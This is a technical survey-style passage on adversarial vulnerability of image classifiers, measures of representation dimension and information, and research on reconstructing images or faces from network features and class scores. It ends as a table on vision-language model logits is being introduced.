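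In the resolution experiment, going from 64 to 400 pixels a side would have multiplied the total distance by 6.25 if the pictures behaved like enlarged digits, and left it unchanged if they behaved like noise. For the most robust VegSeed models, the distance grew by a factor of 1.6, so the required changes were about a quarter as strong as enlargement alone would predict. This drop in robustness is smaller than the 15-fold fall in MSE₉₀ suggests, because MSE₉₀ measures squared changes.

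### Why the theorems do not settle the matter for photographs

The concentration theorem also applies to classes that do not fill the cube evenly, but the guarantee is weaker. If the density of a class is nowhere more than U times that of uniform noise, the share of its images that are correctly labelled and more than ε from any image with a different label is at most U times the expression above. U is 1 for uniform noise but enormous for photographs of one kind of object.

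Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of U by fitting the smallest box around each class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which the class's images vary most. They wrote the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values in an image. For VegSeed, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels a side and 2.91 at 96. U is then at least e^(λn), and the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change reaches roughly λ/π. At 96 pixels this is 0.93, which means changing almost every colour value from one end of its range to the other. The actual attacks needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

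The estimates of λ are rough, because the researchers had only 300 photographs per kind of seed and made at least 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating and otherwise altering them. But no plausible error would bring 0.93 down to 0.001. The theorem therefore does not explain why photographs have adversarial examples, though this does not show that a robust classifier exists. Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved in 2023 that robustness requires at least one class to occupy an exponentially small volume, but that this is not enough unless the classes are also well separated.

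Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class tasks with almost the same input size. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater complexity of the photographs. The mismatch between input and output size cannot explain the difference, because that mismatch was slightly larger for the digits.

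### More tasks and more outputs

If unequal input and output dimensions made networks vulnerable, adding outputs should make them more robust. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained networks to perform several tasks on the same picture. In experiments on two datasets, attacks became harder as the number of tasks they targeted increased. Networks trained on several tasks also tended to resist attacks on a single task better. Mao and colleagues suggest that networks are vulnerable partly because they learn too few tasks.

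The first finding would hold even for a linear map. Suppose each of k outputs responds to a different direction in the picture, and these directions are perpendicular. If moving one output by 1 takes a step of length 1, moving all k by 1 takes a step of length √k. An attack on four tasks at once therefore has to be twice as large as an attack on one, although each task on its own is as vulnerable as before.

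The second finding is stronger evidence, since the attacker has only one task to disrupt. But extra tasks also add training labels, which may lead the network to rely on different features of the image. Isolating the effect of the number of outputs would require adding outputs without adding information. Copying every score, for example, doubles the output dimension but leaves every predicted label unchanged, so it cannot make the classifier more robust.

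Error-correcting output codes come close to testing this. Each class gets a string of bits, and the network predicts each bit separately and chooses the class with the closest string. If any two strings differ in at least seven places, the network still chooses the right class when three bits are wrong. An attacker must then change at least four bits, which takes a step twice as long as changing one if the bits depend on perpendicular directions, by the same calculation as for tasks. More outputs help only to the extent that they depend on different features. If all the bits depend on the same features, one small step can change them all and the code offers no protection.

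Any gain from such a design must also hold against attacks made for it. Shafahi and colleagues describe how training on fast-gradient-sign examples seemed to work until attackers took several steps instead of one. Later attacks defeated a group of defences presented at one 2018 conference, including one that recoded the input pixels. Mao and colleagues themselves call defence against adversarial examples an open challenge.

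The number of classes also affects targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, for classes spread through the cube, the extra distance needed to reach a chosen label is little more than √(ln(1/V)/π), where V is that label's share of the cube. With equal shares, this is 0.86 for ten classes and 1.48 for a thousand, so having a hundred times as many labels would hardly protect any of them. The proof has the same limits as the other concentration theorems, but the experiments also indicate that targeting a label is only a little harder. On VegSeed, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400.

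### How widely confidently labelled images vary

Salvatore and colleagues argue that neither the input dimension nor the output dimension is the one that matters. They measured the images that a network confidently assigns to one class, using 18 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks. These are the same measurements described earlier for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

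They used two measures of dimension, the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour dimension. The participation ratio depends on the overall shape of a cloud of points, so it can be high for a set that is locally simple, such as a thin thread that winds through hundreds of directions. The two-nearest-neighbour dimension is local, like the estimates for natural images by Pope and colleagues. In d dimensions, the chance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than t times as far away as its nearest is t^(−d). With 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 10% farther away for about 15% of points. With 500 dimensions, it is more than 1% farther away for fewer than 1% of points. Like other neighbour-based estimates, the two-nearest-neighbour dimension tends to be too low in high dimensions.

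| Set of images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Confident images, ordinary network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident images, most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

Across the 18 networks, both measures fell as robust accuracy rose from zero to more than 70%. The confident images also lay farther from random noise in the more robust networks. In the most robust ones, a few classes had a participation ratio near 100, and the search sometimes produced images for them that looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Nearly all other confident images looked like noise. For CLIP, the dimension was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

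Salvatore and colleagues' explanation is that a set with so many dimensions lies close to every image. They illustrate this with randomly placed ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072.

Even the smaller figure is a distance of about 7, whereas the attacks in RobustBench can move a CIFAR-10 picture by at most 1.7. The ellipsoids therefore reproduce the trend, but not how close real adversarial examples are to the original pictures.

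The correlation is hard to interpret because each search for a confident image started from random noise. A tiny change is enough to make a vulnerable network confident, so the final images are still almost entirely noise, which varies in every direction. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, practically the same as the result for the ordinary network. The same calculation gives about 131,000 for noise of ImageNet size, and Salvatore and colleagues report over 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

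In a robust network the search has to change the noise much more, and these larger changes give the images more in common. The measured dimension would then fall because the network is robust, rather than the network being robust because the dimension is low. Starting from photographs of other classes would be a good test of this. In an ordinary network the search would make only tiny changes to the photographs too, so the resulting images should have a participation ratio close to that of photographs, even though the network would be just as vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues started from photographs to check the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and strongly correlated with them. However, the dimensions they report come from searches that started from noise.

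Adversarial training, the dominant defence in RobustBench, might separately make networks robust and reduce the variety of confident images, without one causing the other. The link is also loose for individual networks. One with a robust accuracy of 43% had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as an undefended network's. Establishing the cause would require reducing the dimension directly, without adversarial training, and then attacking the network, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way.

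The 18 networks all classify pictures with 3,072 colour values into the same ten classes, yet some get every attacked picture wrong and others get most of them right. Whatever the cause of this difference, it is evidence against the idea that the mismatch between input and output dimensions determines vulnerability.

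## Recovering images from hidden layers

Someone who has a copy of CIFAR-10 can identify any of its 60,000 images from its class scores by running every image through the classifier and picking the one whose scores match. This lookup takes only about 16 bits, because 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 images. Ten 32-bit scores hold 320 bits, which is more than enough for the lookup but far less than the 24,576 bits needed to describe an arbitrary image of the same size. Photographs are more predictable than arbitrary images, so they need fewer bits, but still many more than 16.

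A positive minimum output distance guarantees only that the lookup works for images on the list. Reconstructing an image that isn't on the list depends on what the network's output retains about it and what the reconstruction method assumes about images. Hidden layers can have thousands or millions of outputs, so they are a more promising place to start than the scores.

### What mutual information measures

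Mutual information, I(X;L), is the standard measure of how much a layer's output L reveals about the input X. It is the uncertainty about X before seeing L, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a deterministic network gives each of N equally likely images a different output, no uncertainty remains, so I(X;L) = log₂ N, or 15.9 bits for 60,000 images. A layer that copies the whole picture and a layer that computes one random weighted sum of its pixels both have 15.9 bits of mutual information with the input, although only the first allows a practical reconstruction.

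Treating pixel values as continuous doesn't help, because the mutual information is then infinite for many common activation functions, including tanh and leaky ReLU (Geiger, 2020, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*). Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can encode its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its output, even when deeper layers have fewer units.

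This problem underlies a long dispute about the information bottleneck, the theory that a good network keeps what it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of its input. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) described a fitting phase of training followed by a compression phase, in which layers lose information about the input, and linked compression to good performance on new data. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) found ReLU networks that performed well without compression. Goldfeld and colleagues then showed that the apparent loss of information in deterministic networks was clustering. The earlier studies had sorted activations into bins, and as the activations for images of one class moved closer together, more of them fell into the same bin. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary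 Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) avoided the problem by using networks whose hidden activations are only 0 or 1, which makes the mutual information finite. Most of its 375 networks did compress, but the rank correlation between retained information and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 across designs and datasets, so compression does not reliably improve performance.

Binary activations also produce real collisions. Ten binary neurons have only 1,024 possible patterns, so many of the 10,000 MNIST test images must share a pattern. In one of Nothnagel and Geiger's networks, the information in such a layer fell to slightly more than log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, which suggests that most images had collapsed to about one pattern per digit.

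Wider binary layers bring back the lookup problem. Nothnagel and Geiger drew 1,000 samples of up to 20 random bits. Twenty fair bits contain 20 bits of information, but the estimate levelled off at about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). By then almost every sample was different, so the estimate measured the number of samples instead of the information in the layer.

### Starting from noise

A more direct test is to try to rebuild the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels until the network's features, its activations at a chosen layer, match those of the target photograph. They look for the image x that minimises

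‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ·R(x),

where Φ(x) is the features of x and Φ₀ is the target's features. R(x) is a prior, a penalty that is smaller for images with some property of natural ones, and λ sets its strength.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's prior has two parts. One discourages extreme pixel values, and the other adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, each raised to a power β. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row, either in one jump or in four equal steps. With β = 1, both rises incur a penalty of 1. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25 for the gradual rise. When they used β = 1, their reconstructions from some layers had isolated spikes. Using β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges. Such choices of prior affect how a reconstruction looks even though the features stay the same.

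They tested the method on a network similar to AlexNet, using 100 photographs that were not in its training data. The table shows the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the target, as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs. "Strength" in the table refers to the strength of the smoothness penalty.

| Layer | Strength 0.5 | Strength 5 | Strength 50 |
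|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Third convolution | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
| Second fully connected layer, after ReLU | 10.5% | 10.8% | 15.5% |

These errors measure differences between features rather than pictures, so a low error can mean either that the reconstruction is accurate or that many different pictures have nearly the same features. At strength 50, the fully connected layer has the lowest error in the table, but its reconstructions were less faithful than those from the convolutions. The convolutions gave photographically faithful pictures that became fuzzier with depth, while the fully connected layers gave pictures whose parts were arranged similarly, but not identically, to those in the photograph. From one photograph of a flamingo, the method produced several copies of the bird or its parts, in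 different positions and sizes.

With a much weaker prior, the deep features still matched closely, but the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. Unnatural images can therefore have nearly the same deep features as a natural one, and the prior has to exclude them. But this prior only favours moderate pixel values and smooth regions. It contains no information about birds or dogs, so it cannot have supplied the recognisable parts. Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the features of an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class, and its distinctive shapes appeared in the reconstructions from every layer they show.

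### Width

Badger used simpler networks to separate the effects of width and depth. They were untrained and fully connected, with no activation functions, so they did not need the extra width that ReLU requires. The input was a photograph of a Dalmatian reduced to 29 by 29 pixels, or 2,523 colour values. Badger varied the width of the first hidden layer and tried to recover the picture from the final output, starting from noise and without smoothing.

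With a width of 3,000, the reconstruction kept getting closer to the photograph. According to *Input Representations and Depth*, a longer web version of the work, the distance fell to 0.1 after 200,000 steps. With a width of 2,000, the distance to the photograph did not fall between 1,000 and 100,000 steps, although the output kept approaching its target exponentially.

The difference arises because a layer that turns 2,523 numbers into 2,000 weighted sums loses all information about the input along at least 523 directions. The gradient has no component along these directions, so the search never changes the starting noise there. If the weights are random, the search cannot reduce the distance to the photograph below about √(523/2,523), or 46%, of its initial value, however many steps it takes. With a width of 1,000, the limit is 78%.

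Badger's result shows how much a narrow layer erases, but this limit applies to a search that assumes nothing about photographs. If natural images have an intrinsic dimension of 20 or 40, then 2,000 weighted sums are more than enough to distinguish them, and a method with a good enough model of photographs could fill in the erased directions.

### Depth

Badger then kept every layer at least as wide as the input and added more layers. Although no information was erased, deeper networks produced worse reconstructions after a fixed number of steps. Increasing the number of steps from 500 to 10,000 compensated for the extra depth.

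This happens because the layers contract some directions much more than others. *Input Representations and Depth* gives the example of a network with two inputs that shrinks the first by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the second unchanged. Changing both inputs by 1 moves the output by 1.001 in L1 distance. Changing only the first input by 1,000 moves the output by 1, although this change is 500 times as large. These contractions multiply from layer to layer, so the imbalance tends to grow with depth.

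Unequal contraction also slows the search. Suppose the search minimises half the squared output distance with a step size of 1. In a direction that the network scales by a factor s, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − s². For s = 0.5, less than 1% of the error is left after 20 steps. For s = 0.001, halving the error takes almost 700,000 steps. Badger minimised the L1 distance, so the rates differ, but strongly contracted directions also affect that gradient only weakly.

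Badger measured the instability by inverting a network exactly. All its layers had 2,523 units, so Badger could compute the original input from the output by inverting the weight matrices, though this required 64-bit numbers. Badger then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each output and inverted the result. The median distance from the recovered input to the original photograph was more than 40,000. The typical colour value was therefore wrong by about 800, when valid values run from 0 to 1.

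In a separate run, 220 steps of the search from noise gave an input only 2.84 away from the photograph. Its output was 0.52 from the target, whereas the noise in the exact inversion had moved the output by about 0.05. The search's output error was therefore about ten times larger, but its input was about 14,000 times closer to the photograph. *Input Representations and Depth* attributes this to the starting point, since the search began with pixel values around 0.7 and nearly all the exact inverses had values far outside the valid range. The search barely moves along strongly contracted directions, so the input stays close to its reasonable starting values along them. The starting point therefore supplied information about what images look like, even without an explicit prior.

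### What training adds

In a real image network, a picture can't always be recovered from a layer that has more outputs than the picture has inputs. The fourth group of layers in an untrained ResNet-50 has more than 369,000 outputs for a picture with 268,203 colour values, but Badger could not recover the picture accurately from them because earlier layers had merged some inputs, for example by pooling. Reconstruction from the first convolution, which has over a million outputs, was nearly perfect before pooling but not afterwards.

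Training made reconstructions from the early layers sharper and changed the content of those from deeper layers. When Badger blurred the image slightly at each step to keep it smooth, the reconstruction from the fourth group of layers in the trained ResNet-50 showed a dog with spots that were plausible for a Dalmatian but in the wrong places for this particular dog. The reconstruction from the same depth in the untrained network showed no clear spots.

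Badger also trained a ResNet-50 to classify 10,000 images of random noise with random labels. Reconstructions of an ordinary photograph from this network's middle and deep layers resembled the noise in its training set. Badger concludes that deep layers map any input towards the kind of image seen in training. A reconstruction's appearance therefore depends on the learned weights as well as the target's features and any explicit prior.

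### One layer at a time

How well the original image can be reconstructed from a deep layer depends on the combined effects of all the layers before it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these effects by examining how well each convolution's input can be recovered from its output.

A convolution reads its input one patch at a time. If its filters cover 3 by 3 positions and the input has 128 channels, each patch contains 9 × 128 = 1,152 numbers. A layer with 128 filters turns them into 128 outputs. For each layer, Spiridonov and colleagues took one patch from each of 40,000 images and fitted a linear decoder, which estimates every number in the patch as a weighted sum of the outputs plus a constant. They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images, using

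R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches).

A perfect reconstruction has an R² of 1, and always guessing the average patch gives 0.

They tested nine networks trained on ImageNet. In VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50, GoogLeNet, SqueezeNet, AlexNet and DenseNet121, R² fell from about 1.0 in the first convolution with filters larger than 1 by 1 to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last. In MobileNetV2 it fell only from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

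The researchers found a better predictor than depth, which they call effective compression. It is the number of directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in the patches, divided by the number of outputs. Nominal compression instead divides the number of values in a patch by the number of outputs, but patches may vary in far fewer directions than they have values. Four convolutions in ResNet50 have the same patch size and number of outputs, so of the two measures, only effective compression distinguishes them.

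| Convolution in ResNet50's second stage | Nominal compression | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Block 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Block 3 | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Block 4 | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

In block 2, about 450 directions account for nearly all the variation among patches of 1,152 numbers, so the 128 outputs have less variation to preserve, and the decoder recovers much more. Effective compression correlated more strongly with R² than nominal compression did in every network with enough layers to analyse, with rank correlations ranging from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. Layers with an effective compression below 1 had an R² near 1 at any depth. These layers include the 1-by-1 convolutions that increase the number of channels in ResNet50 and MobileNetV2.

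A layer may retain information about its input even when the R² for a patch is low, because neighbouring patches overlap. With 3-by-3 filters and a stride of 1, most input values affect the outputs at nine positions, but the decoder uses only one of these positions. A layer with 128 input channels and 128 filters has a nominal compression of 9 for each patch, but its complete output has as many numbers as its complete input. A decoder that also used the neighbouring outputs could recover more.

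A high R² does not mean that the original picture can be recovered. In the last convolution of VGG16, R² was 0.98 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 when it was trained on CIFAR-100. For ResNet18, the figures were 0.93 and 0.49. Replacing each layer's weights with random ones left the average difference between the two datasets almost unchanged, so the difference comes from the inputs to the layers. Earlier layers have probably reduced CIFAR-10 pictures to fewer directions, as neural collapse would predict for ten classes. The last convolution then preserves nearly all of its input, but that input has already lost much of the picture.

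### How much the decoder contributes

Even a linear decoder can use regularities in image patches. If two neighbouring values are nearly always equal, it can recover both from an output that depends on only one of them. Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained and random weights on the same patches, so the decoder had the same regularities to use in both cases. The average difference in R² was small, from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. In 10 of 13 networks, including four trained on the CIFAR datasets, the trained weights preserved less than random ones. Most of the recoverable variation therefore comes from the layer's shape and inputs rather than from what its weights have learned.

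The small net effect of training combines two opposing changes. The researchers took random weights and copied one property of the trained weights onto them at a time. Copying the directions to which the trained layer responds raised R² in 11 of the 13 networks, while copying how strongly it scales each direction lowered R² in all 13. Training thus seems to point the filters towards directions in which patches vary a lot, but to scale those directions in a way that makes recovery harder. In ResNet50, copying the directions added 0.035 to R², copying the scaling subtracted 0.021, and matching how often each unit is active subtracted 0.022. Overall, R² was only 0.003 lower with trained weights than with random ones.

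R² is also a lower bound, because a more powerful decoder might recover more of the image. In a test of 20 layers, each with classifier-trained, random and reconstruction-optimised weights, larger decoders made little difference where effective compression was below 1. Where it was 1 or more, they kept improving the reconstruction in over half the cases. For nearly every layer, the reconstruction-optimised weights preserved more than either of the other two sets, so the number of outputs alone does not explain the lost information.

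R² gives more weight to directions with high variance. If one direction accounts for 99% of the variance and a hundred others share the rest, a decoder that recovers only the first direction has an R² of 0.99. Mutual information can rank layers differently because it also counts the low-variance directions. To compare the two measures, Spiridonov and colleagues used 3-by-3 black-and-white patches, which have only 512 possible forms. They had to add noise to the outputs, because without it each output would have identified its patch exactly. With noise, the rank correlation between R² and the information retained was 0.85 for a linear decoder and 0.97 for the best possible decoder.

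### Recovery from noisy features

Recovery is useful in practice only if it tolerates small errors in the features. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, tested whether it does by adding random noise to the features of 64 ImageNet photographs before inverting them. Their main network was VGG19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers.

The disturbance was measured by correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original features and the noisy ones. Reaching a distance c takes noise with about 1/(1 − c)² − 1 times the variance of the features, or about ten times at c = 0.7. Even with that much noise, reconstructions from VGG19's lower layers stayed within a correlation distance of 0.1 from the original photograph.

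The recovery is partly due to the decoder. Onoo and colleagues adjusted the weights of a second network that produces the picture, rather than adjusting the pixels directly. This technique, called Deep Image Prior, needs no training images, but the structure of the second network biases it towards natural-looking pictures over noise. To see how much this contributed, they added noise to the photographs and fitted the second network to the noisy pixels, without using VGG19. The table compares the largest disturbance from which they could recover the photograph to within 0.1. The output counts assume pictures of 224 by 224 pixels.

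| Where the noise enters | Number of values | Largest correlation distance | Noise variance ÷ original variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, without VGG19 | 150,528 | 0.32 | 1.2 |
| Block 1, first convolution | 3,211,264 | 0.81 | 27 |
| Block 2, first convolution | 1,605,632 | 0.78 | 20 |
| Block 3, first convolution | 802,816 | 0.73 | 13 |
| Block 4, first convolution | 401,408 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Block 5, first convolution | 100,352 | 0.11 | 0.3 |

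The prior alone can remove noise about as strong as the picture, but it cannot explain the much greater tolerance in the first three blocks. In block 4, the average tolerance is only slightly above the pixel baseline and varies widely between photographs, and in block 5 it is below the baseline. The researchers repeated the inversions by adjusting pixels directly and report that their main findings do not depend on the prior.

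Redundancy probably explains most of the tolerance to noise in early layers. The first convolution has 21 outputs for every colour value in the picture. If a number is stored 21 times with independent noise in each copy, averaging the copies divides the noise variance by 21. Real features are not simple copies, but a similar calculation applies to small changes. Most of the random noise need not affect the search, because only about 5% of its squared length lies in directions that a change to the picture could produce. Noise aimed in those directions would be much more damaging, because it would make the features match a different picture.

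Onoo and colleagues also tested pictures made of random pixels and found no tolerance to noise in any layer. They suggest that tolerance reflects how well the network has learned to represent similar pictures. For the early layers, Deep Image Prior is a more likely explanation, because it resists producing noise, whereas those layers have many redundant outputs even for random pixels. Inverting the same features by adjusting pixels directly, instead of using Deep Image Prior, would show which explanation is right.

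## Recovering images from class scores

An ImageNet classifier's 1,000 class scores retain a good deal of information about the particular picture, although training rewards the classifier only for naming the right class. Using only a photograph's 1,000 scores, Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for images with matching scores and could identify some of the photograph's visual elements in the results.

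### Averaging the possible images

*Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) replaced the search with a decoder, a second network trained on many pairs of score vectors and photographs. Training minimises the squared difference between the decoder's picture and the original, so the optimal output is the average of all natural images that could have produced the scores. If a pixel is black (0) in half of those images and white (1) in the other half, an output of black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, while mid-grey gives 0.25. The decoder's pictures are therefore blurred wherever images with the same scores differ.

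The decoder used AlexNet's scores to recover the colours of a photograph and the rough positions of large objects. In one test, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue, and the decoder reproduced the new colours. Setting the five highest scores to zero hardly affected the result, so most of the information was in the low scores for the other classes.

When they also let the classifier's weights change to help the decoder, the reconstructions from 1,000 numbers became much more accurate. As with the single convolutions that Spiridonov and colleagues tested, the number of outputs alone did not explain the lost detail.

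### A generator that takes scores as input

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, produced much sharper pictures by asking for one plausible image instead of an average. Their method is a GAN that works as follows:

1. A trained classifier with fixed weights turns a 64-by-64 photograph x into 1,000 scores, z.
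2. A generator turns z and 120 random numbers into a picture. The scores influence every stage of the process by setting the scale and offset of the activations in each channel.
3. A discriminator takes a picture and a list of scores and computes (w₁ + W₂z)·Ψ(x), where Ψ(x) is a list of features that it has learned to extract from the picture. The w₁ part rates how realistic the picture looks, and the W₂z part rates how well it agrees with the scores.
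4. As in any GAN, the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator rates highly.

This training doesn't compare the generated picture with the original pixel by pixel. The discriminator also never runs the classifier on a generated picture, so agreement with the scores is only approximate. When Teterwak and colleagues passed reconstructions of correctly classified photographs back through a standard ResNet-152, the network assigned the original label to only 49.3% of them, so many of the reconstructions lie outside the pre-image of the scores.

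The researchers tested the method on photographs that neither the classifier nor the generator had seen in training. The reconstructions generally preserved colour, texture and background. They did not preserve left-right orientation, exact positions, finer background details or the number of objects, such as the players in a hockey scene. The classifiers had trained on mirrored and shifted copies of pictures, which may have taught them to ignore orientation and position. When the researchers kept the scores fixed and changed the random numbers, the generator often produced mirror images, but not upside-down ones.

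Photographs that the classifier had mislabelled were reconstructed about as well as the others, so the scores can still hold the content of a picture when the label is wrong. When photographs were rotated by 90 degrees, textures survived fairly well, but animals, which are nearly always upright in ImageNet, came out badly distorted. Reconstruction quality thus depends partly on how closely the picture resembles the training data.

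### Robust networks are easier to invert

Teterwak and colleagues trained separate generators for a standard ResNet-152 and an adversarially trained (robust) one. They compared each reconstruction with its original using LPIPS, a perceptual distance based on features from a trained network. The average distance was 0.314 for the robust network and 0.376 for the standard one. Four people also compared the reconstructions of 64 photographs, and in 76.5% of comparisons they judged the robust network's version to be closer to the original.

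For the robust network, an older method by Dosovitskiy and Brox scored slightly better on LPIPS (0.309) than the new method, but people preferred the new method's pictures 87.5% of the time. The older method trains on a measure much like LPIPS, which probably explains its good score. The comparison between robust and standard networks avoids this problem because it uses the same method for both.

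Here the network that was harder to fool was easier to invert. This is some evidence against the idea that a network becomes more vulnerable as it gets closer to being invertible, although recovering a recognisable picture is not the same as having no collisions. Reconstructions of attacked images suggest a reason. After an attack that changed no pixel by more than 0.1, the standard network's scores for a fire engine produced a picture with a different colour and shape that no longer looked like a fire engine. The robust network's scores still produced pictures with most of the original content, even when the attack had changed the label. If tiny changes to an image can move the scores as far as a change of subject does, a decoder will have trouble identifying the subject.

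Later work with a different decoder supports the same conclusion. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) trained a simple generator to reconstruct images from the features of an adversarially trained network. Its reconstructions were better than those of generators for standard networks.

### More information or a better arrangement

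Teterwak and colleagues' decoder doesn't rely on the classifier's gradients, so they conclude that scores from robust classifiers contain more information about the image. But a decoder of limited size also does better when the same information is easier to extract. Mutual information can't distinguish these explanations, because it is the same for any two networks that give no two test images the same scores.

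Two scores can both distinguish the images in a dataset but differ in how much they reveal about what is visible. Suppose b is the brightness of an object and n is the strength of a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, too weak to see. Both vary independently by about 1 from picture to picture. One network computes b + 0.01n and another computes 0.01b + n. Either score would almost certainly differ between any two photographs in a dataset, but the first reveals the brightness to within about 1% of its typical variation, while the second reveals almost nothing about it. An attacker can also change the second score a great deal by adding more of the invisible pattern.

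*Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that robust networks do not simply retain more information. Adversarial training reduced Fisher information, which reflects how strongly a network's features respond to small changes in the image, yet the features became easier to invert. Linear classifiers trained on these features also performed better on new tasks that differed greatly from the original one. Because a linear classifier can use only information that is arranged simply, this result favours the explanation that robust networks arrange information more simply.

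These measurements concern the features just before the class scores, so they don't settle the question for the scores. Training larger and larger decoders on the scores of both networks would help answer it. If the gap closed, the standard network's scores would have contained the same visual information in a form that is harder to decode.

### Reconstructing faces from the training data

Privacy researchers have found a similar link with robustness in model inversion, a different kind of attack. The attacker has the network but not the scores of any photograph, and tries to produce a recognisable picture of a class, such as one person in a face classifier. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) found in *Robust or Private?* that adversarial training made such attacks feasible on CIFAR-10. In a standard network, the attacker's search tends to end at one of the many meaningless images that the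 network confidently assigns to the class.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested the link by training a face classifier to rely on features that are useful for classification but easy to disrupt and invisible to people. A separate network identified the right person in 84% of reconstructions from an ordinary classifier but only 6.5% of those from the altered one. The altered classifier remained accurate on ordinary photographs but was more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

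However, the choice of judge can reverse the result. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) had two judges score the same reconstructed faces.

| Classifier under attack | Faces identified by a standard judge | Faces identified by an adversarially trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training | 67.6% | 93.4% |

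Each judge did better on faces reconstructed from a classifier trained like itself, so neither column is a neutral measure of what a person would recognise. Smith and colleagues also show that the results depend heavily on the attack. For one defence, changing the loss function and raising the learning rate tenfold increased the standard judge's success from 10.5% to 69.2%. A failed reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a network has discarded the information.

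The effect of adversarial training may also depend on its strength. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training against very small changes made inversion less accurate, while training against larger ones could increase leakage.

### Releasing fewer scores

Many services report only the few highest scores. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, tested how much protection this gives, using a classifier for 530 people's faces. The attacker could submit pictures and see the scores but did not know the classifier's weights. The attacker trained a decoder on photographs of other people, then used it to reconstruct faces from the highest 10, 50 or 100 scores, or from all 530.

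A decoder trained on complete score lists produced meaningless pictures when given only a few scores, but one trained on similarly shortened lists produced recognisable faces even from ten. With fewer scores, the faces became more generic. For one photograph taken from the side, the reconstructions from 10 and 50 scores showed the person from the front, while the reconstruction from 100 scores showed the person from the side.

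This complicates Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that the five highest scores reveal little about the image. They trained their decoder on complete lists of scores, so it may have failed partly because the shortened lists differed from its training data. A decoder trained on only the top five might have done better.

Yang, Chang and Liang also trained classifiers for 10, 50, 100 and 530 people and gave the decoder all the scores each time. More outputs again meant more accurate reconstructions. But a classifier for more people also trains on more faces and has to make finer distinctions, so the improvement may not come from the number of outputs alone.

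The decoder's training data can matter as much as the scores. In another experiment, adding a large collection of celebrity photographs to the decoder's training set reduced the average reconstruction error from 0.107 to 0.0083. The classifier and its scores were the same in both cases, so the extra photographs could only have taught the decoder more about faces and how the classifier scores them.

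Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) measured the effect of releasing fewer scores in vision-language models, which compute a score for every word or word fragment in their vocabulary. They showed the models computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer on whether a particular object was present. They then trained linear classifiers to predict other facts about the scene from the scores the models computed for that answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

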